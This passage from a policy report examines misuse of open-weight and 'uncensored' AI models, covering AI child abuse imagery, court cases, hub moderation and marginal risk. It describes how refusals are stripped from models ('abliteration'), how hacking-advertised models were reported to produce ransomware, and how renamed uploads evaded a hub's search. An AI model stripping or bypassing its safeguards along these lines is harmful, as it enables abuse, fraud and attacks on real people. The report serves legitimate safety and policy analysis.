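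AI images made up about 1% of the 449,298 child sexual abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But the foundation placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

None of these totals separates images made on home computers from images made through websites. The evidence about tools comes from what the analysts see on offenders' forums. *Harm without limits* describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice", because they run locally and nobody moderates them. Members of some dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, fearing the company could identify them, and some forums ban people who use such services. CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023) reported that the foundation's technology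 chief, Dan Sexton, already believed the images came from open-source software running on people's own computers.

The files that offenders exchange are stronger evidence than their conversations. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models for making abuse images. Some reproduced the likenesses of known victims, child actors or young athletes. Most of the models are probably small add-ons that work only with a generator whose weights are available, so their circulation shows that offenders use open-weight generators, though some may run them on rented computers.

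These add-ons also harm real people. One survivor, whom the foundation calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained add-ons on the images of her abuse and give them away, so strangers can keep making new pictures of her.

The images the foundation finds belong, as a group, in the "probable" grade, but the share made with local models could be well below 100%. Someone who makes pictures through a website has less reason to join a technical forum, so the forums probably overrepresent local users. The foundation has also found companion chat sites that generate criminal images during chats, and members of the public reached some of these sites by clicking advertisements on mainstream social media. Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024) describes another hosted service, where users made abuse images for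 months and the site left them on its public pages.

It is harder to establish whether AI images also lead people to abuse children. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that such images may lower viewers' inhibitions and that the anonymity of local models makes offending easier. Their argument about how offending develops is theoretical. *Harm without limits* cites a 2021 Finnish survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents reported seeking contact with children after viewing abuse material. That survey predates Stable Diffusion, so it cannot show whether AI images have the same effect.

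### Prosecutions and the programs they name

The clearest individual case is that of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man indicted by a federal grand jury in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* alleges that he used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a 15-year-old boy. Investigators recovered evidence of his prompts from his devices. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) adds that he had modified Stable Diffusion. An NBC News passage reproduced in Stanford CIS's *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* appears to describe the same case and mentions add-ons made by other users of the program.

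This is enough for the "identified" grade, although the Justice Department did not explicitly say in its announcement that the program ran on Anderegg's computer. People can also use Stable Diffusion through websites, but the add-ons and the evidence on his devices make local use very likely.

On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana upheld the dismissal of one of the four charges in the case, possession, according to ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps AI-generated abuse images at home if the images depict no particular child. They followed earlier Supreme Court decisions, including one that protects the private possession of obscene material, according to a summary on law.co. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain. The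 appeal was about whether the possession charge could go ahead, so it did not test the evidence about the software.

After the ruling, prosecutors in those three states can no longer charge someone just for keeping such images, so private use of local generators could appear less often in court records. The effect may be small, because anyone who generates an image has also produced it, and the production charge against Anderegg stands.

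Other cases are harder to assess. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed* describes how Hugh Nelson, from Bolton in England, altered photographs of real children and sold the results. He used a program called Daz 3D, according to PetaPixel's *Man Jailed for 18 Years for Making AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice announced the conviction of Cody Prater, a repeat offender who had made violent abuse images with AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* covers the case of Anthaney O'Connor. A New Zealand court jailed Blair Noble for putting children's faces on adult bodies, according to Neal's *Objectionable AI* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (2024) describes a child psychiatrist in North Carolina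 who altered pictures of real, clothed children.

| Defendant | Outcome | How the source describes the tool | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderegg | charged in 2024, with three of four charges remaining | Stable Diffusion, modified | identified |
| Nelson | 18 years in prison | Daz 3D, a program with an AI function | unidentified |
| Prater | convicted at trial | "text-to-image program" | unidentified |
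| O'Connor | 5.8 years in prison | AI | unidentified |
| Noble | jailed in 2026 | AI, on a phone | unidentified |
| North Carolina psychiatrist | 40 years in prison | a web-based AI application | hosted, so outside the scale |

Nelson's case shows that even when the program is named, it may be unclear whether an unrestricted open-weight model was involved. Daz 3D is desktop software for making three-dimensional figures, and these accounts do not show that its AI function relied on such a model.

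Some of the "unidentified" cases, in which the software is described only vaguely, could involve the same software that Anderegg used rather than a hosted tool. Prosecutors have to prove that the images are illegal and that the defendant made or kept them, and they may not need to name the generator to prove either.

All three cases came to light after the offender had dealt with other people. Instagram reported Anderegg's account for distributing the images. Nelson exchanged and sold images in internet chatrooms. O'Connor contacted the police himself to report another man's sexual interest in children. Someone who generates images alone and never shares them may not attract attention.

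### Fake nudes of real people

Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which the Internet Watch Foundation runs with the helpline Childline. They made 420 reports of images they believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records that analysts had confirmed abuse material in 268 reports involving suspected fakes by the end of June. These figures include images altered with ordinary editing software, so they belong in the "unidentified" grade.

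The best-known school cases involve apps and messaging services more than image generators run on home computers. *Harm without limits* describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 reported fake nudes made with "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. In South Korea in 2024, coordinated networks on Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

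A teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate has little reason to install a generator at home when an app will make one from a single photograph. Local tools do play some part, since users of 4chan prefer them to commercial nudify services, and people have published on model hubs tools for making fake nudes. But there is no good figure for the share of victims whose pictures came from a local model.

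### Why images leave a better record than text

An abuse image is illegal in itself in many countries, so a hotline can count it and the police can keep it as evidence. When officers seize a computer, they may find the images, the generator and the prompts together. According to *Harm without limits*, image files sometimes contain a record of the model and add-ons that made them, although offenders can remove this record.

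Text seldom works this way. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person, ChatGPT or a local model wrote it, and possessing the email is rarely a crime. Someone who asks a local model about explosives may leave no trace except a chat history on their laptop, which the police will see only if they already have a reason to search the laptop.

Harmful images are better documented than harmful text partly because people put more effort into looking for them. The Internet Watch Foundation has monitored AI-generated abuse images since early 2023 and visits the forums where offenders discuss their tools. No comparable public hotline collects harmful text from local models.

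### Criminal services built on unrestricted models

Lin and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of criminal services, searching GitHub, underground forums and directories of AI websites. Their results are often useful for identifying models but contain little information about victims.

The researchers used seven directories to collect 853 websites advertised as uncensored, and kept 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified at least some of the models behind 65 of these by checking settings pages, reading users' discussions and monitoring network traffic. Fifty-two of the 65 used at least one unrestricted model.

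Lin and colleagues class 43 of the 52 websites as providing malicious services, but their definition includes erotic roleplay and erotic stories. Thirty-seven sites offered erotic roleplay, eight offered erotic stories, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code (some offered more than one). So at most ten of the 52 offered a service that most people would connect with cybercrime.

Even those ten are not necessarily criminal. WhiteRabbitNeo, one of the services in the study, advertised itself as a "cybersecurity co-pilot", but its home page also showed requests for help with attacks, so it could appeal to both security professionals and criminals.

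All 52 websites are hosted services. Their operators make money from unrestricted models, but their customers do not run those models at home. Most of the sites also offered ordinary or closed models, so a customer who misused a site may not have used an unrestricted model.

The paper's largest case study is of Muah.AI, an erotic roleplay service. Because the service is hosted, it left evidence that would not be visible if each customer had run the model at home. The researchers found from discussions on the chat platform Discord that two of its models were renamed versions of Dolphin. They also counted 183 accounts whose owners reported paying for a subscription, which cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. They cite reporting by 404 Media, based on hacked data, that some prompts on the service described child sexual abuse. Muah.AI prohibits such prompts and has begun to remove them, though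 some users have found ways around the rules.

The GitHub search gives more direct evidence about local use. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 repositories by hand and found 229 applications that use unrestricted models. Most ran locally and had harmless purposes. The reviewers judged 14 of the 229 (6%) malicious. Eleven of these were for erotic roleplay, three were for erotic stories, and none were for hacking.

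That 6% is far below the 25% of GitHub projects that 10a Labs classed as "explicitly malicious". Part of the difference may be real, since 10a Labs searched later and found seven times as many projects. But 10a Labs used an AI to sort the projects, while Lin and colleagues' reviewers sorted theirs by hand and agreed closely with each other. Both studies define the term so broadly that neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of local applications that people use for crime.

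The third search covered three underground forums: Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. The researchers narrowed 16,106 listings to 32 that concerned the models they had identified. About 20 promoted applications, including WormGPT and NanoGPT, which their sellers claimed were based on GPT-J. In the other dozen or so, users explained how to set up a local alternative instead of paying for such a service.

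Those dozen listings are the study's best evidence that people interested in cybercrime want local unrestricted models. They show that someone offered advice, but not that anyone followed it or attacked a victim, so they count as "claimed" use. Thirty-two listings are also too few to show how common the practice is.

The models' labels suggest that sex is a much more common theme than hacking. Lin and colleagues sorted the 11,598 models they found by the purposes given in their tags and descriptions, matching 3,446 with erotic roleplay and 413 with offensive cybersecurity. But a label indicates what a producer thinks people will want, and someone can write malicious code with a general model without that label.

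### From a service to an actual attack

None of these searches found proof that malware written or controlled by a local model has infected anyone's computer. To show that, investigators would need to recover the model from the attacker's computer, or find that malware on a victim's computer contacts a model. They would then have to check where the model ran, because malware can send its requests to an open-weight model on a company's server.

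Investigators also need to establish that the program was used in a real attack. Researchers sometimes build malicious software to show that a technique works, so a working sample is not evidence that anyone was harmed. A prototype would count as a demonstration even if it used a local unrestricted model throughout.

The malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found are a different problem, because the danger came from the trojan and the hidden instructions, not from the missing refusals. An attacker could hide the same things in an ordinary model.

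### Terrorism and violence

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors how terrorists use technology, keeps a list of attacks and plots in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals cover AI tools of every kind, so they don't show how many cases, if any, involved a local or unrestricted model.

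Huo notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards. A would-be attacker who already has ChatGPT on a phone may never look for another tool, especially if it answers enough questions. Without a breakdown by tool, the 30 cases as a group can only be classed as "unidentified". A list of the 11 tools, with the number of cases for each, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

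The figure of 70 deaths counts people killed in attacks where AI played some part. The attackers might have killed as many people without it, so the figure does not measure deaths caused by AI, let alone by unrestricted models.

The most specific claim about an unrestricted model comes from a chat room of Islamic State supporters. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that Huo cites, someone there claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for destroying Trump Tower. This is in the "claimed" grade. The person may have been boasting, and an "uncensored" AI could be either local or hosted. Huo mentions no attempted attack.

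Demonstrations have probably influenced legislators more than this kind of case. In late April 2026, members of the House of Representatives watched NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, demonstrate models that do not refuse requests. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that people could use such software to "destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction". A demonstration can show that a model responds to a request without showing that a terrorist has used such a model or that the answer would have worked.

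Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries more about the encouragement these models give than the information. He told Huo that some altered models respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further toward violence. This is plausible, and a search engine would not cause this harm in the same way. But Hunter described how the models behave and gave no example of someone they had influenced.

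### Fraud, self-harm and harm to minors

Huo's example of fraud is also only a claim about intentions. According to research by the security company Alice, someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. It is unclear whether the first user took the advice. Even if they did, a victim would hear only the call and could not tell which model was behind it. For fraud, more than for most harms, a lack of identified cases would therefore be weak evidence that none exist.

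Some parents have accused AI chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Huo mentions these accusations in a discussion of popular chatbots, which have safeguards. Relatives of someone who used a hosted chatbot may find the conversations in that person's account. If the person used a local model, the only copy may be on their computer, and relatives would need to know that the program existed and how to open it.

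Lin and colleagues matched 237 models with a category called "self-harm and mental health". The category is too broad to show how many of these models encourage self-harm, and a keyword on a model's page is not evidence that anyone came to harm.

The strongest evidence of harm to minors again involves images. Anderegg allegedly described his use of Stable Diffusion to the 15-year-old boy and sent him several of the pictures. If so, the boy was a direct victim in a case where the program is known. Children whose faces appear in fake images are also victims, but the tool used is usually unknown. UpGuard found roleplay about the sexual abuse of fictional children on open servers, with no identified real victim.

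### Missing cases and inflated ones

No provider keeps records of local use, so a case becomes known only if the user shares something, confides in someone or is investigated for another reason. Comparing known hosted cases with known local cases would therefore make local models look safer than they are.

After a bombing or a mass shooting, investigators normally examine the attacker's devices and have a fair chance of finding a local model, although the public may not learn of it for months or years. Someone who quietly uses a model to write abusive messages or plan a small fraud may never be caught. The absence of a known case is therefore stronger evidence that local models have not contributed to major attacks than that they have not contributed to ordinary crime.

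Incident trackers do not correct the problem, because they depend on what has already become public. Their categories can also be confusing. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Anderegg appeal as an AI incident in an entry titled *US Court Rules Private Possession of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Protected* (2026), which has a summary written by AI. The entry dates from August 2026, more than two years after Anderegg's arrest, so anyone counting entries by date could mistake the court ruling for a new crime.

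The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020* (2025) covers UpGuard's discovery of leaked roleplay prompts. An automatic classifier filed it under privacy and marked the cause as unintentional. Those labels are reasonable if the incident is the leak, but someone searching the database for deliberate misuse could miss the prompts about child abuse. The database also lists Meta, whose Llama models people run with llama.cpp, as a developer, although the leak resulted from how the owners had set up their servers.

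Publicity, on the other hand, can inflate the numbers. Many of the organisations that study unrestricted models sell security products or campaign for new rules. Alice, for instance, tests AI models for their developers, and Huo's example about scam calls came from its research. Companies like Alice have more reason to publicise a worrying forum post than a dull one, though this doesn't make the example false.

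The Internet Watch Foundation also campaigns. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) presents its 2025 figures alongside a poll in which 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The foundation has also offered to help audit AI models. Its most dramatic statistic, a 26,385% rise in AI videos, is correct but starts from only 13 videos. The count itself is more trustworthy than most figures about AI misuse because trained analysts assess each image or video against the law.

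Broad definitions can inflate totals even when researchers have nothing to sell. Lin and colleagues count erotic roleplay between adults as malicious, so a headline about "hundreds of malicious applications" may suggest far more cybercrime than they found. People who make or promote unrestricted models have an incentive to play down harm. Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Huo that criminal use simply follows from AI models being tools.

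Overstatement by campaigners and vendors mostly distorts how people describe known activity, while missing records reduce how much activity becomes known, so one does not cancel out the other. Police forces could fill some of the gaps in the records with little effort by noting, whenever they seize a computer in a case involving AI, which model the suspect used and whether it ran on that machine.

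## What do the hubs forbid, and what do they remove?

Hugging Face forbids models designed for hacking and sexual content made without consent, but it has no clear rule about models that merely no longer refuse requests. It enforces its rules unevenly. In November 2026 it disabled five files containing malware within about a day of a public warning. Yet in 2025 it hosted a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress for almost five months. Copies of popular models usually survive a removal, but a hub still strongly influences what casual users find first.

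### The problem before there was a policy

Hugging Face had to deal with a notorious text model before it had rules for such models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how, in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained the existing model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the site.

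Three days later Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, wrote that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people use it without technical skill. The staff eventually blocked all access, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale think that models are hard to moderate because they only partly resemble ordinary content. Like ordinary content, a model can reproduce material from its training data, and websites have long experience of judging such material. But a model trained on hateful posts could help one person build a hate-speech detector and another run a harassment campaign, so moderators have to guess what strangers will do with it rather than judge it by reading it, as they would a post. People can also build harmful systems from general-purpose models that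 nobody designed to do harm.

A year after Kilcher's experiment, Hugging Face published *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which made consent a "core value". The company also promised to step into conflicts between users and repository owners "only when necessary".

### What the policy covers

ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, captured Hugging Face's current policy several times in 2026. The policy bans "restricted content", which is "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The list in its *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* includes any sexual content involving minors, sexual content "created without explicit consent", terrorist content and other people's private information.

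ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* contains the passage most relevant to unrestricted text models. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

None of these clauses mentions refusals or safety training. A model advertised for writing ransomware is fairly clearly banned. But someone who removes a general model's refusals may only want it to write horror stories, and the model's ability to write malicious code comes from the laboratory that trained it. As Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks. Hugging Face could read the ban on generating malicious code as covering any model that writes malware when asked, but that might also ban many ordinary models, since even the unmodified ones in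 Sokhansanj's test answered some harmful requests.

Hugging Face can remove unrestricted models without a new rule. It reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Stokel-Walker reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, so Hugging Face has either chosen to allow them or declined to decide.

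A newer clause in Hugging Face's terms might already cover these models. People who upload a model must now take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others will use it to generate sexual images of children or pro-terror material. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had changed its terms after a warning. Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse. If Hugging Face learns of a breach of the new terms and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

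This clause is about what other people might do with a model, so the producer's purpose matters less. Someone who removes a text model's refusals has made it more likely to write sexual stories about children, and it is hard to see what "appropriate steps" they have taken to prevent that. Read literally, the clause could cover a large share of unrestricted models, but it is unclear whom it binds. The regulator describes it as binding all account holders, while ConductAtlas labels it as a duty of Australian users.

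### Tags, reports and appeals

Hugging Face also has milder measures than removal. A repository's owner can add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which is meant to spare people violent or sexual content they did not ask for, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Visitors then click through a warning, as ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* describes. The warning is on the website, so someone who downloads the model from inside a runner may never see it.

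Owners can also make people accept conditions before they download the files. This gives the owner some control over who gets the model from that page, but none over copies in other accounts. When users flag a model, Hugging Face may make it less visible, disable it, or ask the owner to add access conditions or make it private.

Anyone can report a repository by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. The report then opens a public discussion on the repository's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This works well for a model that fails to load, but it is much worse for a woman who discovers a model of her own face, because the people using the model can see her complaint. She can avoid this by emailing the company's safety team.

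An owner who disagrees with a removal or suspension can complain to Hugging Face's legal department or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas. If the owner files a valid objection to a copyright claim, the person who made the claim has 14 US business days to take legal action.

### Models advertised for hacking

In early October 2026 Hugging Face enforced its hacking ban by removing an unrestricted version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The removed version's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. The maker of the remaining GLM version said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and people had to accept conditions before downloading it.

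Neither of those names refers to hacking, so the policy could explain the difference in treatment. But Hugging Face still hosted models that other accounts openly advertised for attacks, including versions of DeepSeek-4.1 and an "offensive security" model from huihui-ai, one of the leading producers. Another GLM-5.3 derivative was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

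It is difficult to infer a rule from one unexplained removal. Somebody may have reported only that listing, or the staff may have objected to its name. If the name was the problem, the producer can easily get around the rule by uploading the same weights under a blander name. The term "offensive security" is also ambiguous, because security professionals use it for authorised work.

These models may be of real use to an attacker. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, after the researchers removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request. However, browser makers have presumably fixed many of the known flaws, and the second set of tests measured compliance more than skill.

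Hugging Face acted much faster against the five "uncensored" models with hidden malware. The researcher published the findings on 27 November, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported the next day that the hub had disabled the models. This decision was easier because the files attacked the people who downloaded them, which is clearly against the policy, and a moderator did not have to guess at anyone's intentions. Disabling the listings did not protect people who already had the files, so Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, urged readers to check which local models were on their computers.

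### An audit of image-editing tools

The ban on sexual content without consent is clearer than anything Hugging Face has written about refusals, so it is a fairer test of enforcement. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics studied Spaces, which are apps on Hugging Face that let people use a model in their browser. It identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that the site ranked as most relevant on 25 June, then gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person. Seven of the top nine models complied.

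A single request cannot measure how reliably a model complies. But the researchers did not disguise what they wanted, so the seven models evidently had no dependable safeguard against the most obvious misuse. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026).

AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Space, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. It received more than a thousand requests in a week, although the researchers never advertised it for adult use. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or at least 600, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize someone. Women were the targets in 95% of cases. Almost 7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, involved a child.

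There could be far fewer people than requests, because the Space never returned a picture and some people probably tried several times before giving up. People who wanted an ordinary edit may have left for another tool sooner, which would raise the sexual share of requests. But even if the true share were half as large, it would be hard to call this a rare misuse of a neutral tool.

Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output. The Next Web goes too far in treating this as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy. Creators can add these checks themselves, and Hugging Face can also enforce its policy by removing Spaces, which the 3% doesn't count.

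These results concern a hosted service, and most of what Hugging Face could do about Spaces would not affect a model on someone's own computer. But the results suggest a limit to any ban on altered models. The models behind the most prominent Spaces may well be ordinary releases that nobody modified to remove a safeguard. If so, Hugging Face could delete every model labelled "uncensored" and people could still use the site to undress someone in a photograph.

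Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, to the French media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, the French police's service for reporting illegal online content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Brandstätter (2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission said it was examining them.

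### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai hosts image models, including add-ons that reproduce a particular person's likeness. Gorwa and Veale described nonconsensual sexual images as a problem there in 2023. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, and the ban sent thousands of models to another hub.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users began organising an archive on Discord when Civitai first hinted at new rules, and sped up after the announcement. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 of the models, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site. The archivists re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, using a program, also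 hosted there, that transferred them in batches.

They gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. To find a copy, users entered the model's old name, old address or digital fingerprint on a separate website, which showed sample pictures and linked to the copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's moderators could have used the same fingerprints to find the files, and 404 Media found them using the researchers' list.

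So Civitai's ban had some effect. The 5,000 copies cover about a tenth of the deleted models, though some of the others may have survived elsewhere. Copies also became harder to find for anyone who did not know about the archive, which still offered them for free on a much larger and more respectable site.

404 Media noted that Hugging Face's policy does not explicitly forbid models that imitate a real person. Some of these models could have a legitimate purpose, such as satire. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, but the great majority depicted female celebrities.

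The news site Transformer then found dozens of models whose filenames made their sexual purpose explicit, which are much harder to defend under the policy. One made sexual images of the teenage-looking actress, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Most of the archive's celebrity models seemed to come from a few accounts, one of which mentioned the project in its profile.

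Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models in its article. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed some, but several were still available, including a video model of the same actress with a description that referred to a film she made at 15. It had not banned the accounts that uploaded the most. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, told Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", but did not respond when asked whether it was looking for such models itself.

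Hugging Face's next known step was to change its terms, which Australia's regulator announced that November. The AI Forensics audit eight months later suggests that the change did not lead to widespread filtering on Spaces, though the new clause covers children and terrorism, not sexual images of adults. The available evidence on Civitai is mostly about the 2025 deletions and doesn't show how well the site has since kept out new models of real people.

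### Rules on other sites

GitHub hosts code more than models, including many programs that use unrestricted models. Its written rules are more specific than Hugging Face's about sexual images and more permissive about hacking. GitHub's synthetic media policy bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" using AI to make sexual images of children, extremist propaganda or sexual media of people without their consent. Moderators are supposed to consider the context, including how the owner has configured and marketed the project.

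For security tools, GitHub takes almost the opposite approach. It allows software that can be used for both defence and attack, assumes that people who post it mean well, and restricts a particular tool only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. GitHub would accept a program advertised for testing a company's defences, but a model described in the same words might break Hugging Face's rule against content designed to gain unauthorized access.

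| Site | What it bans | Models that merely lack refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | content designed for hacking, sexual content without consent, any sexual content involving minors | no clear rule, and thousands are available |
| GitHub | AI projects that promote or suggest making abuse images, extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual media | no clear rule, and 10a Labs found 1,643 projects that use them |
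| Ollama's registry | unclear | available, and the company promoted three in 2023 |
| LM Studio's catalogue | unclear, but staff choose the featured models | available through the search of Hugging Face |
| ModelScope | unclear | unclear |

The table's entries for Ollama and LM Studio are based on the companies' practices, which are weaker evidence than written rules because the companies can change them without telling anyone. LM Studio depends heavily on Hugging Face's decisions, since a model that disappears from Hugging Face also disappears from LM Studio's search. Ollama depends on Hugging Face less because it keeps its own copies. The gap for ModelScope also matters, because it is a large Chinese hub and an obvious place to put a model that Hugging Face has removed.

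### How much should a host remove?

Defenders of open hosting, whose view The Next Web summarizes, argue that Hugging Face neither builds nudify tools nor sells them for that purpose. They say that if Hugging Face is responsible for what people do with the models it stores, then GitHub and every cloud provider are responsible in the same way. They think safeguards belong in the model and in the law.

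Models without safeguards also have legitimate users. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, says most of the demand for them comes from research. Weidmann is an interested party, and the evidence on users points at least as much to fiction and roleplay. But Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who is critical of Hugging Face, agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. A hub that banned them all would inconvenience these users, and if it tried to make exceptions, it would have little way of checking who they were.

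A determined criminal can remove a model's safeguards without help, but Woodward criticises the wide availability of unrestricted models, telling Stokel-Walker that it is "not altogether helpful that they're available to one and all". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further and argues that the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it. eSafety compares hubs to app stores, which act as gatekeepers for software they did not write.

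Hugging Face is more like an app store than a cloud provider, because it ranks models and displays them to the public, and for Spaces it also provides the means to run them. Its executives have also set themselves a high standard. Transformer reports that in 2024 some of them wrote in *Teen Vogue* that nonconsensual deepfake pornography must end.

The argument that a model is a tool is convincing for a general text model with its refusals removed, because it can do almost everything the original can and people download it for many different purposes. The argument is much weaker for an add-on that reproduces one actress's body and is labelled for use with a pornographic image generator. Hardly anyone could have a legitimate need for it, and a moderator can see its purpose from the filename. Hugging Face could remove such add-ons without settling the harder question of whether to allow unrestricted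 text models. Its failure to remove all the ones that journalists reported is hard to justify as respect for researchers.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi would like a compromise between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. Hubs could try such a compromise by keeping unrestricted models available but leaving them out of rankings and requiring a login. That would slow down casual users more than determined ones. It would work only if the hub applied the same conditions to copies, or a redistributor could offer the same model without them.

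### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, expected to close in 2027, could change who makes these decisions. In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". According to the announcement, it will continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder", and developers will be able to choose their own models, software and cloud providers without having to use Nvidia's chips.

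These promises are mainly about competition. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use and publishes more open models and datasets on Hugging Face than anyone else, so other companies might fear that it would favour its own products. Huang mentions safety only in passing, once when he argues that open models help AI advance safely and once when he lists it with reliability and model evaluation as things Nvidia's engineering can help improve. He doesn't mention the content policy, the number of moderators or models that don't refuse requests.

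"Every model builder" could include people who remove refusals, but it more likely refers to the laboratories and companies that compete with Nvidia. The sale could loosen or tighten moderation. Nvidia has publicly committed to openness, which would make a broad ban awkward. But it is a much larger company than Hugging Face, with more customers and governments to answer to, and the changes at Civitai and in Hugging Face's own terms both followed outside pressure.

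## Does open distribution add risk beyond what people could already do?

Open distribution has probably made it much easier to produce sexual images of real people and of children, and in 2026 it began to give attackers strong hacking tools. Whether it makes terrorist attacks more likely is far less certain. The added risk also depends on the part of open distribution in question, because publishing a model's weights, hosting copies that rarely refuse requests, and making those copies easy to install each help different people.

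### Marginal risk

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if a dozen websites already explain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore argue that the useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm from deliberate misuse that open models add beyond what people could do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

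1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

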